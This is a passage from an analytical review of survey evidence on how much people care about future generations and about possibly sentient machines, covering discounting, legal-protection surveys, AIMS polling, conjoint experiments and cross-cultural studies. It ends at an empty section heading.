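Someone born in 2300 will be able to think and suffer as people alive today can, so rules that base moral standing on sentience, agency or likeness to humans include her without any dispute about her mind. A rule based on relationships might leave her out, since nobody alive today will meet her. Few people openly deny that she matters, but it is hard to tell from surveys how much weight they give her, partly because questions about "the future" can measure several other things.

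### Four attitudes to the future

A patient person gives up something now to have more later in her own life. She may also care about her descendants, or about future people in general. She may think it is good to create happy people, so that a future with more of them is better than one with fewer. A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others.

| Attitudes | A case that separates them |
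|---|---|
| Patience; care for descendants | A man saves hard for his retirement and plans to spend it all, leaving his children nothing |
| Patience; care for whoever lives later | A woman never saves a penny but campaigns for the safe burial of nuclear waste |
| Patience; valuing new happy lives | A couple budget carefully for old age and wouldn't mind if theirs were the last generation |
| Care for descendants; care for whoever lives later | A man buys his grandchildren a house on high ground and votes against flood defences for the town |
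| Care for descendants; valuing new happy lives | A mother would do anything for her son but sees nothing good in there being more happy people |
| Care for whoever lives later; valuing new happy lives | An engineer wants a dam to stay safe for whoever lives below it in 300 years, but doesn't mind whether anyone does |

Economists have measured patience widely. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) cites a study that covered 53 countries. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites an average discount rate among adults of about 0.33 a year, which means that £133 next year is worth only £100 now. If people discounted the lives of others at the same compound rate, a life in 100 years would count for this fraction of a life today:

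1 ÷ 1.33¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 ÷ 2.4 trillion

If people discounted future lives at the rate that figures on patience suggest, the deaths of 8 billion people a century from now would matter less to them than one death today. Hardly anyone would accept that, so these figures are a poor guide to concern for future people.

Some survey questions mix patience with concern for future people. Researchers in Japan asked people how much extra tax they would pay now if each additional percentage point took a point off the future tax rate, over a 30-year horizon. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (2026) points out that older respondents are much less likely to live to see the benefit. An 85-year-old who agrees to pay more is therefore probably thinking of someone else, though a 30-year-old may just be patient.

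Surveys about "future generations" come closer to measuring moral concern, although respondents may be thinking of their own grandchildren. Far fewer studies measure whether people think it is good to create happy people.

### Legal protection for people not yet born

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter summarise their surveys of more than 1,000 American adults and more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. Both samples thought the law should protect people in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they believed it does now. That would give far-future people roughly the level of protection that participants thought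 living people already have.

The gap between actual and desired protection was wider for the far future than for the near future, but this doesn't mean that people care more about the far future. Suppose someone thinks the law gives people in the near future 40 points of protection and people in the far future 20, and she wants it to give them 70 and 60. The gap is 30 points for the near future and 40 for the far future, even though she wants less protection for people in the far future.

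The professors and the public gave similar answers to these questions. Martínez and Winter also asked the professors whether the law can feasibly and predictably influence the distant future. About three-quarters thought it could do so at least 100 years ahead, and 41 per cent thought it could do so at least 1,000 years ahead. Law professors have some reason to think highly of what the law can do, so these answers are better evidence of their confidence in the law than of its actual influence.

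Martínez and Winter then put their questions to 2,938 participants in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), they report that participants widely favoured more legal protection for future people. Participants also supported giving legal personhood and standing (here, the right to have a case heard in court) to at least some people in both the near and the far future. In some lawmaking scenarios, participants put future people's interests ahead of present people's.

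This is good evidence that the attitude isn't limited to English-speaking countries. But none of the ten countries is low-income, and the sample averages fewer than 300 people per country. A percentage based on 300 answers can easily be off by 6 points by chance, so the study could detect only fairly large differences between countries.

The 0 to 100 questions also don't require trade-offs, so a respondent can give every group 100 points. A lawmaking scenario that makes respondents choose between present and future people is more demanding, though they still give up nothing themselves. Governments have also found it easy to make promises about future people. Martínez and Winter cite a finding that about a third of the constitutions now in force mention future generations, mostly in connection with the environment.

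### Councils, courts and reserved seats

Support for protecting future people might weaken once people consider who would do the protecting. Fairbrother (2024) asked 1,000 online panel members in each of six countries (Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States) about ten specific proposals. The Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research foundation, published the results in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*.

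A publicly funded council of experts was the most popular proposal in every country except the United States, where it came fourth. People also tended to like reserving seats in parliament for members under 35, making legislators debate a law's effects on future generations before passing it, and letting citizens sue the government on behalf of future people. Lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular in all six countries.

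Respondents also disliked the proposal to make future generations pay for programmes that would mostly benefit those generations. It was the only one of the ten proposals that would have shifted costs away from respondents. Some may have thought it unfair to charge people who can't object, which would be a sign of real concern for them. Others may dislike public debt.

Punitive proposals were especially popular in lower-income countries. The right to sue the government ranked second or third in Brazil, India, Italy and Nigeria, but lower in the United States and lower still in Sweden. Fairbrother suggests that people who distrust their politicians look to the courts to restrain them. At one point he attributes the pattern to "lower-inequality" countries instead, probably by mistake, since Sweden is far more equal than Brazil.

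The Indian and Nigerian samples contained too many young, urban and educated people, and Fairbrother warns against comparing countries directly. Rankings within a country are more reliable than average scores, because a tendency to agree with everything would raise the scores of all ten proposals without changing their order.

Fairbrother also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four messages, one of which warned that better representation of future generations would probably mean paying more for things that benefit them. The warning had no detectable effect on support, but it gave no amount, and he accepts that it may have been too weak to affect respondents.

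### When protection has a price

The largest survey evidence on sacrifice comes from Europe. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed EU opinion polls of 109,513 people in 34 countries, conducted between 2009 and 2011. The polls asked whether people agreed that reforms were needed for the sake of future generations, even if they required some sacrifices in the present. More than 70 per cent agreed in every country except Latvia (48 per cent) and Lithuania (under 60 per cent). Agreement was almost unrelated to politics, age or sex, and was slightly more common among people who placed themselves higher in society.

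The statement doesn't specify what the reform is, how large the sacrifice would be or who would make it. Latvia and Lithuania had just been through severe recessions and spending cuts, so people there may have found "sacrifices" easier to imagine. Answers also depend on the form of the question. In older European polls, the share of people who gave future generations as a reason to protect the environment ranged from 25 to 79 per cent. Some of these polls recorded whether people brought up that reason themselves, while others had them pick it from a list.

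For *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (2020), Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed 4,723 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019. They asked how much respondents cared about the quality of life of people not yet born, and whether they would accept a lower standard of living so that people in the future could live better. In all four countries, most respondents chose 5 or more out of 10 on both questions.

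The researchers then asked about policies to reduce either global warming or the national debt, presented as sacrifices by people today for people in the future. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that the government would do this by raising taxes. The table shows the share who scored 5 or more for caring, and the estimated support for climate policy from someone with average concern and average trust in institutions.

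| Country | Care about future people (5 or more out of 10) | Support for climate policy (0–10) | Support if it means higher taxes (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 74% | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Spain | 83% | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| South Korea | 54% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| China | 95% | 7.9 | 7.6 |

Mentioning taxes lowered support in every country, by about a point in Sweden and Spain and a quarter of a point in China. Support did not collapse, but the question didn't say how large the tax would be, so a respondent might have had £20 a year in mind, or £2,000.

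People who oppose the taxes may still care about future people. Those who trusted parliament, the media, business and universities were more supportive, and across the four countries trust predicted support about as well as concern for future people did. Fairbrother and colleagues infer that many people care about the future but doubt that the policies will help. However, they also found that people who had read about taxes were less confident in government policies generally, including those unrelated to tax. This weakens the explanation, because some of the doubt may be a way to justify not wanting to pay.

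To the extent that voters' doubt is genuine, their reluctance to pay is weak evidence of how a controller would treat future people, because a controller wouldn't need to trust a government to carry out its wishes.

People may also underestimate how widely others share their concern. Good Good Good's *New study* describes two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total. Respondents cared substantially about future generations but systematically underestimated how much other Americans did.

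A newer survey covers more of the world. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in seven countries to rate twelve possible duties to future people from 0 to 6, where 5 meant "appropriate". The table shows the average rating for each of two duties and across all twelve.

| Country | Avoid harming future people | Make sure they are as well off as people today | All twelve duties |
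|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.95 | 4.72 | 4.77 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.79 |
| Japan | 4.65 | 3.97 | 4.35 |
| China | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.99 |
| India | 5.22 | 5.06 | 5.19 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.46 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| South Africa | 5.46 | 4.84 | 5.24 |

In every country, people accepted a duty not to harm future people more readily than a duty to make them equally well off. Ratings were lowest in Japan and highest in the UAE, South Africa and India. The differences between countries may partly reflect how people use rating scales, since Hiromitsu and colleagues found that people strongly tended to rate nearly every duty as good. The online samples from the poorer countries were also young and urban, although the researchers adjusted for this.

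Respondents then imagined their government proposing a tax rise to fight climate change, and picked any of the twelve principles that they found a persuasive justification for it. Only 9 per cent picked none. When explaining their answers, 18 per cent of this group mentioned tax, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else, and many of them had rated the duties themselves highly. They seem to have objected to the tax more than to the idea of owing something to future people. But the survey included no question about whether respondents would accept the tax, and they might vote against it even if they found a justification persuasive.

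Hiromitsu and colleagues also cite earlier research on public finances, in which people became keener to postpone burdens as the burdens were described more explicitly. Together, these studies suggest that most people sincerely want future people to do well and will accept some unspecified cost, but that their support weakens as the cost becomes more concrete. These surveys didn't require anyone to part with real money, so they can't show how much people would actually give up.

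The surveys also don't cleanly separate concern for strangers from concern for descendants. People with children expressed more concern in the surveys by Fairbrother and colleagues and by Hiromitsu and colleagues. Parents were also slightly more supportive of new institutions in all six countries where Fairbrother asked about such institutions. Parenthood may widen people's concern, or parents may answer with their own family in mind. The results for age are less consistent. Older people were less concerned than younger ones in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, but in the seven-country survey they rated duties to future people slightly higher.

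### How fast concern falls with time

There is very little evidence from several countries on how concern for people changes the further in the future they live. Even Hiromitsu and colleagues' survey asks about "those who will live in the future", which could mean in 20 years or 20,000. Martínez and Winter distinguish the near future from the far future, but two broad categories can't show how steeply concern falls. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that economists could ask living people how to balance the interests of different generations, but that this "is not the practice".

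The shape of the decline matters as well as its speed. Suppose someone gives a person living in 100 years half the weight of a person alive today. If her concern falls by the same percentage every year, it halves again each century:

weight after 1,000 years = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

But people's patience about their own lives seems to follow a hyperbolic curve, which falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A hyperbolic curve that also gives half weight at 100 years would give:

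weight after 1,000 years = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 0.09

The two curves give similar values for the next century but differ by a factor of about 90 after 1,000 years. It is unclear which of them, if either, describes concern for other people.

People may also seem to neglect the future for other reasons. *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate* (2026) quotes the economist's 1995 view on cutting emissions. He thought it would be strange for rich countries to give up a per cent or two of their income for 50 years to help Indians and Chinese living 50 to 100 years later, yet refuse a tenth as much to help those already alive. Someone who won't pay to help either group may care little about foreigners, whenever they live.

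Schelling added that the poor of his own day had stronger claims than later generations, who would probably be richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. If an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, it would do about a seventh as much good then as it does now. So even a person who gave everyone equal weight, whenever they lived, would rather help the poor today.

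Most people don't seem to reason this way. Fairbrother and colleagues found that people who expected future generations to be better off than themselves were more willing to make sacrifices for them, perhaps because optimists also trusted institutions more and had more confidence in the policies. A better test of concern over time would adapt the $1,000 question from the universalism survey to compare a stranger alive now with an equally well-off stranger alive in 100 years.

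### Is it good to create happy people?

Someone can care about whoever lives in the future without caring how many people do. This distinction matters most for human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes the view that extinction would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive. On this view, it would be only slightly worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy people would consider extinction much worse than such a disaster, because it would also prevent what could be a great many happy lives.

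Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, writes that many people seem to regard creating a person as morally neutral if that person's well-being would fall within a certain range. He argues that this view tends to give us reasons to want no future people at all. Suppose a policy would lead to 100 births, 99 of them lives within the neutral range and one a life of misery. The miserable life counts against the policy and the other 99 do nothing to offset it, so on this view it would be better if none of the 100 were born. Only lives above the neutral range could outweigh the miserable one.

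But people may not hold the neutral view when researchers ask them directly. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They preferred populations with more total happiness and also those with higher average happiness, though these preferences can conflict. Some even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. For example, adding ten people at −5 to a world of ten people at −10 raises the average from −10 to −7.5, but lowers the total from −100 to −150. Participants preferred the better total more strongly when prompted to reflect, so first reactions to such questions are an unreliable guide to considered views.

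Fairbrother and colleagues asked people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China whether they favoured increasing the world's population. Some received no extra information, while others first read that future people could still enjoy a high standard of living and that a larger population would give more people the chance to live. Estimated support out of 10 rose from 4.2 without this information to 5.6 with it in Sweden, from 5.5 to 6.4 in Spain, from 5.3 to 5.6 in South Korea and from 6.0 to 7.1 in China, although the South Korean increase could be due to chance.

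Some people therefore oppose a larger population because they assume it would make everyone poorer, not because they think extra happy lives have no value. The reminder that more people would get to live may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Even with that reminder, Swedes and South Koreans on average only slightly favoured a larger population.

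## Concern for machines

People born in 2300 will be able to suffer, but it is unclear whether any machine could. Surveys about machines therefore cover three different questions: whether any existing system is sentient, whether a sentient system would matter morally, and whether it should have legal rights.

Suppose Amina thinks chatbots feel nothing, but that it would be wrong to torment a machine that could suffer. She still wouldn't let such a machine own property or sue people. The law can forbid cruelty to dogs without giving dogs rights of their own, and she thinks a similar law would be enough for machines.

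Other combinations also make sense. A man who believes his chatbot has feelings might think only human feelings count. A lawyer might want to make machines legal persons even if they feel nothing, so that people can sue them as they sue companies.

### American opinion since 2021

Much of the American evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which researchers at the Sentience Institute began in 2021. The surveys of 2021 and 2023 covered 3,500 adults in total, in nationally representative samples. By 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. About one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient, according to a summary by Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*. These figures set a minimum for how many people share Amina's views:

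respect but not legal rights: at least 71 − 38 = 33 per cent

respect, but neither legal rights nor a belief that sentient AI exists: at least 33 − 20 = 13 per cent

The true share is probably higher, because the 13 per cent figure depends on assuming that everyone who thinks sentient AI exists wants respect for it but not rights. Some of these people will be unsure about the other two questions instead of answering no. "Respect" is also a weak test of moral standing, since people respect flags and graves.

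Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults about sentient AI and eight other groups. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects each group and how much it should. They also said which groups include at least some legal "persons", and which should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. They were asked to assume that sentient AI exists and can feel pleasure and pain. The table shows seven of the nine groups.

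| Group | Protection now | Protection it should have | Includes legal persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People abroad | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

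Participants wanted the law to protect sentient AI about twice as much as they thought it did, but less than any other group except corporations. Most don't seem to have based their answers on sentience alone, since they wanted more protection for rivers and trees than for sentient AI. Some may have wanted to protect rivers for the sake of the people and animals that depend on them.

Legal status is a poor guide to moral concern. Participants wanted less protection for corporations than for any other group, yet two-thirds would let corporations sue. So although only a third would grant personhood to sentient AI, the rest may still think its suffering matters. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to grant it personhood, but they were not clearly more likely to let it sue.

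These attitudes changed little after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared responses on 93 measures between 2021 and spring 2023 and found clear changes in only nine. People felt more threatened by AI, thought existing systems were better at analytical thinking, and felt more concern for animal-like companion robots. Slightly fewer people thought that sentient AI deserves respect, and slightly fewer supported welfare standards for it, but both declines could be due to chance.

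*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results of the third wave, conducted in November and December 2024. In the nationally representative sample of 1,099 American adults, 17 per cent thought that sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent thought it didn't and 38 per cent weren't sure. The fall from about one in five who thought it existed could be due to chance, but the belief had evidently not become much more common after two years of talking chatbots.

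Support for banning the development of sentient AI has risen more clearly, from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. It is hard to tell whether this reflects moral concern for machines, because a ban could also protect people from them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium until 2050 on creating artificial experience to prevent machines from suffering, but many respondents probably wanted to protect people, given that the sense of threat had grown.

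Pauketat and colleagues also gave the 2024 survey to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than the other respondents. The gap was nearly half a standard deviation, judging from the reported standard error, but only about a seventh of a standard deviation on how people should treat sentient AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in moral concern. Martínez and Winter also recruited through Prolific, so they may have somewhat underestimated Americans' concern.

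The number of people who say current AI is conscious depends heavily on how the question is worded. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of people surveyed thought tools such as ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is slightly aware would count towards that two-thirds but might well answer no to the AIMS question about whether sentient AI exists.

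Ordinary Americans don't seem much more inclined than specialists to believe that AI will have subjective experience. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. Rost reports that the two groups' median estimates of the chance of this happening by 2034 were between 25 and 30 per cent. Both groups supported welfare protections for AI that might be sentient.

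### Which machines people would rather not harm

"Sentient AI" could mean a talking robot, a program in a data centre or a digital copy of a human brain, and people may feel differently about each. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment that tested which features make a difference. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Because the researchers vary the features at random, they can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

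The 1,163 American participants, also from Prolific, each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings. The two descriptions in each pair listed the same seven of the study's 11 features. One being might cooperate with humans "to a great extent", for example, and the other "not at all". Participants chose which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. The table shows how much more often they chose a being with the highest level of a feature than one with the lowest.

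| Feature | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body rather than none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid being damaged | 12.2 |
| Provides companionship rather than entertainment | 11.5 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Acts without human control | 10.6 |
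| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is highly rather than somewhat intelligent | 8.4 |

For emotional expression, the middle level raised the chance by 10.1 points. The three levels appeared equally often, and participants always chose one being out of two, so the average chance of being chosen had to be 50 per cent:

no emotional expression: 50 − (0 + 10.1 + 22.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 39 per cent

a great deal of emotional expression: 39 + 22 ≈ 61 per cent

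Intelligence comes last partly because Ladak and colleagues didn't include an unintelligent being, since such a being could hardly recognise emotions or cooperate. Intelligence comes third, behind moral judgment (12.4 points) and emotional expression (12.0), if one compares only the step from "somewhat" to "to a great extent".

Four of the top five features concern how well the machine would get on with people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and give it moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. If so, a machine that suffered but refused to cooperate would get less concern than a friendly one that felt nothing. Participants may instead have taken moral judgment and emotion as signs of a richer mind. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Ladak and colleagues described only what the machines did. They avoided saying that any machine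 had feelings, since some people think machines can't have them.

A human-like body also raised the chance of being chosen by 9.3 percentage points more than a robot-like body did, even though the descriptions often included emotions and other signs of a mind. This fits the idea that people extend more concern to beings that resemble humans.

People aren't always good at predicting what will sway them. When participants in a preliminary study directly rated the importance of 24 features, language ranked fourth and emotion recognition eighth. But in the experiment, emotion recognition had a much larger effect than language.

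The experiment ranks machines against each other but doesn't show how much anyone cares about them. A participant who thought it was fine to smash any robot still had to pick one from each pair. Some may have thought about the act instead of the machine, since kicking a robot feels different from deleting a program. Ladak and colleagues asked 20 more people to explain their choices, and most gave reasons about the machines themselves. Nearly half said they chose the machines that seemed more human.

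### Do East Asians grant machines more standing?

Few surveys have used comparable questions in enough countries to test the common claim that East Asians are more willing than Westerners to treat machines as beings that matter morally.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds of questions. About one in three believed that their AI might be conscious, according to the same organisation's *How the World Lives with AI*. "Might be" is easy to agree with, since 55 per cent of Americans in the 2024 AIMS survey either thought that sentient AI existed or weren't sure. With an average of about 90 people per country, spread over seven rounds, the sample is also too small for reliable comparisons between most countries.

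Surveys about rights give the claim little support. Martínez and Winter cite research in which only a minority of people in Japan, China and Thailand favoured legal rights for robots, as in the United States. The minority could still be much larger in some of these countries than in others.

The best evidence for the claim comes from experiments in which people play games with artificial partners. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans. They nevertheless cooperated less with the agents than with humans, but only when this served their own interests. They also felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting machines.

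*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared people in the United States and Japan in two games that required a choice between self-interest and mutual benefit. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, whereas Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. According to *Philosophy*, a press release from LMU Munich, the researchers suggest this is because people in Japan feel as guilty about mistreating a well-meaning robot as about mistreating a person.

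People who treat humans and machines equally don't necessarily treat machines better than others do, just as universalism doesn't necessarily mean generosity. Suppose Americans cooperated with 70 per cent of humans and 45 per cent of machines, while Japanese people cooperated with 45 per cent of each. The Japanese would be more even-handed, but machines would be treated equally well in both countries. This is plausible because Japanese players in the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma gave human strangers only about a third of their units.

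Guilt is better evidence of moral concern than cooperation, but it isn't conclusive. Someone may feel guilty about behaving meanly without thinking that they wronged the machine.

Other experiments show more similarity between the two countries. In one set, both Japanese and American participants cooperated less with machines than with humans. This bias weakened when the machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity, and friendly emotional expressions could overcome it. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that Japanese and American participants blamed robots in similar ways for their choices in moral dilemmas. But a person can blame a robot for failing to do what it owes others without thinking that anyone owes it anything.

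The evidence therefore supports only the claim that Japanese people may treat cooperative machines and humans more alike than Americans do. It doesn't show that they grant machines more moral standing, and there is no good reason to extend the finding to China or South Korea.

### An index of readiness

Rost's Sentience Readiness Index ranks 30 countries and the European Union by how well prepared their institutions are for the possibility of sentient AI. It does not measure how much people care about machines. Policy and the readiness of professions such as law and medicine each count for 20 per cent of the score. Institutional engagement, research, public discourse and the ability to adapt count for 15 per cent each.

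The United Kingdom scores highest, with 49 out of 100, ahead of the European Union (47), the United States (45) and Japan (44). South Korea scores 36 and China 29. Nearly half of the UK's points come from research and adaptability, and a country with good universities and flexible institutions could score well on both even if nobody there cared about machines. China is among the highest scorers for institutional engagement because it requires AI ethics committees, but Rost notes that these committees focus on security, economic competitiveness and social stability.

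"Public discourse" comes closest to public opinion, but it covers the quality of media reporting and debate. A country's newspapers could publish excellent articles about AI sentience while their readers conclude that machines don't matter morally.

The scores are also rough. Language models produced them, and Rost's organisation, the Harder Problem Project, revised them over several rounds of review. No independent experts scored the countries without seeing the models' answers. Different runs gave the Netherlands between 30 and 50 points, which would have ranked it anywhere from 19th to first if other countries' scores had stayed the same. Rost accepts that small differences between countries may be noise.

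### Answers about imaginary machines

People answering surveys about moral concern for sentient AI have to imagine it, whereas surveys about animals cover creatures they have seen. In late 2024, 25 per cent of Americans thought sentient AI was impossible and another 40 per cent weren't sure. Nearly half recalled none of the experiences of AI on a list that included conversations, books and films of robot abuse.

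People who are told to assume that a machine is sentient may not fully do so. Suppose that Martínez and Winter's participants thought a truly sentient machine deserved as much legal protection as an animal (73 out of 100), but reduced their answers because they doubted that it could feel. They would give the average answer of 50 if they put the chance of sentience at:

50 ÷ 73 ≈ 68 per cent

Fairly mild doubt about whether machines can feel could explain the entire gap in concern between machines and animals. Alternatively, people may think that a machine's pain matters less than an animal's. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking participants, after they have rated the machine, how likely they thought it was to feel anything.

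A second weakness is that people can say an imaginary machine deserves respect without having to give up a useful assistant or pay more to run it. Ladak and colleagues compare this to privacy, which people say they value but often neglect online.

But people may also care more about a machine once they get to know it. Ladak and colleagues cite a study of Replika, a companionship chatbot, in which users felt guilty about "killing" it by deleting the app, and about not giving it enough emotional support. These people chose to have an artificial companion, so they aren't typical. Still, they reacted very differently from the players in the games, who exploited machines without guilt. People's answers to hypothetical questions could therefore overstate their concern for machines they use at work and understate it for machines they confide in.

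Greater familiarity with AI won't necessarily raise concern for it. In the 2024 AIMS data, people who read and watched more about AI tended to feel more moral concern for it, but Prolific users, who were more familiar with AI than the general public, felt less concern than the public did. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that users' stated preferences don't reliably predict whether they will attribute consciousness to AI, so asking people in advance may reveal little about how they will react.

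The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that many Americans accept in principle that a sentient machine would matter, but poor evidence of how much weight people would give it, particularly if there were someday a great many such machines.

### Are animals a guide?

People have lived with animals for thousands of years, so their treatment of animals might suggest how they would treat sentient machines. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people might come to accept that machines are sentient and have interests, but still deny them social and legal protection, as they do with farmed animals.

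Belief in animals' minds is widespread. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* surveyed more than 1,000 people in 67 countries, and over 90 per cent believed at least somewhat that animals have their own languages, cultures and emotions. This belief hasn't stopped people from farming animals on a huge scale. Nearly half of Americans in Martínez and Winter's survey would let animals bring lawsuits, but campaigners are still trying to win such rights for them.

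Sentient machines would probably be useful too, so their owners would have a motive to deny that the machines feel anything. Such motives had a real but small effect on American meat-eaters' beliefs about animals' minds. The effect could be larger for machines, because people more easily believe what suits them when the evidence is unclear, and the evidence that a pig feels pain is much stronger than the evidence about any machine.

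Yet machines differ from animals in ways that could win them more concern. A machine could ask people in their own language not to hurt it, and it could have a human-like body. But its manufacturer could decide what it says about its feelings. Ladak and colleagues cite the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argue that designers should make AI systems provoke reactions that match their moral status. A company could instead train a sentient system to seem indifferent, or an unfeeling one to plead for its life, and people who relied on the systems' behaviour would misjudge both.

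Machines may also seem dangerous in a way that chickens don't. If people's concern for machines depends on feeling safe, it could fall as machines become more capable, regardless of the evidence about whether machines have feelings.

The treatment of animals has also improved in some ways. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals, without requiring proof of sentience first. Rost thinks this approach could in principle extend to machines. It would allow their interests to be considered when ministers make policy, but would not give them the right to sue.

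## Whether breadth of concern is one trait or several

Researchers have mostly studied concern for strangers, animals, future people and machines separately, but an actor who controlled the future would affect them all. If people who care about strangers also tend to care about the other groups, a single number could describe that actor's moral concern fairly well. If not, the actor could be generous to every living human but indifferent to chickens, or protect forests but neglect refugees.

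### Concern for people and concern for nature

The Moral Expansiveness Scale provides a simple test, because each respondent rates their moral concern for a range of entities, from relatives to rose bushes. In the scale's first study, of 117 Americans, Crimston and colleagues found that people who cared more about out-groups (foreigners, people of other religions and supporters of opposing parties) also tended to care more about dolphins, chimpanzees and cows. The correlation was 0.36 for these animals, 0.26 for fish, chickens and bees, and 0.15 for forests, reefs and parks. The last correlation could be due to chance.

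Concern for the two sets of animals, by contrast, correlated at 0.81. The averages below leave out villains, as well as family and friends, whom nearly everyone put in the inner circle.

two categories of people: average correlation 0.64

two non-human categories: average correlation 0.64

one category of people and one non-human category: average correlation 0.30

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means about 62 per cent of people in the top half for concern about the out-group are also in the top half for dolphins, chimpanzees and cows, compared with 50 per cent if there were no link. Careless answers weaken correlations, but allowing for them raises the 0.36 only to about 0.43. Some people may also rate everything generously, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

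The thirty answers have a high internal consistency (0.92, where 1 is the maximum), which might suggest that they measure one trait. But a long questionnaire can reach that figure even if its items are only loosely related:

average correlation between items = 0.92 ÷ (30 − 29 × 0.92) ≈ 0.28

A later study by Crimston and colleagues separates concern for people from concern for nature more clearly. They asked 289 Americans to imagine that a dictator was about to kill a group of beings, but would spare them if someone volunteered to die instead. Participants said how many beings would have to be at risk before they would volunteer themselves. The table shows how strongly their willingness to die correlated with identifying with all humanity and with feeling connected to nature.

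| Who or what is at risk | Identifies with all humanity | Feels connected to nature |
|---|---|---|
| People from one's hometown | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| People in Africa | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| People with an intellectual disability | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Prisoners | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Ants | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Coral reefs | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Redwood trees | 0.08 | 0.13 |

People who identified with humanity were more willing to die for other people, but not clearly more willing to die for ants, reefs or trees. Feeling connected to nature was not linked to willingness to die for people. Yet both traits had the same correlation with total moral expansiveness (0.39), so a high total could reflect either one.

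Participants who were willing to die for one group were usually more willing to die for the others too. This may partly reflect how much each participant wanted to stay alive, so it is not clear evidence for a single trait.

### Prejudice against people and animals

Research on prejudice gives some support to the idea that breadth of concern is a single trait. Waytz and colleagues cite earlier studies of social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. People with a stronger preference were more likely to believe that humans are superior to animals and to approve of exploiting them. One of the studies found that this preference links prejudice between human groups with prejudice against animals, perhaps because people who think strong groups should dominate weak ones apply that belief to both.

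This is better evidence that some people disregard many groups at once than that others care about all of them, because a person can reject hierarchy and still give very little weight to anyone outside her family.

### Effective altruists and organ donors

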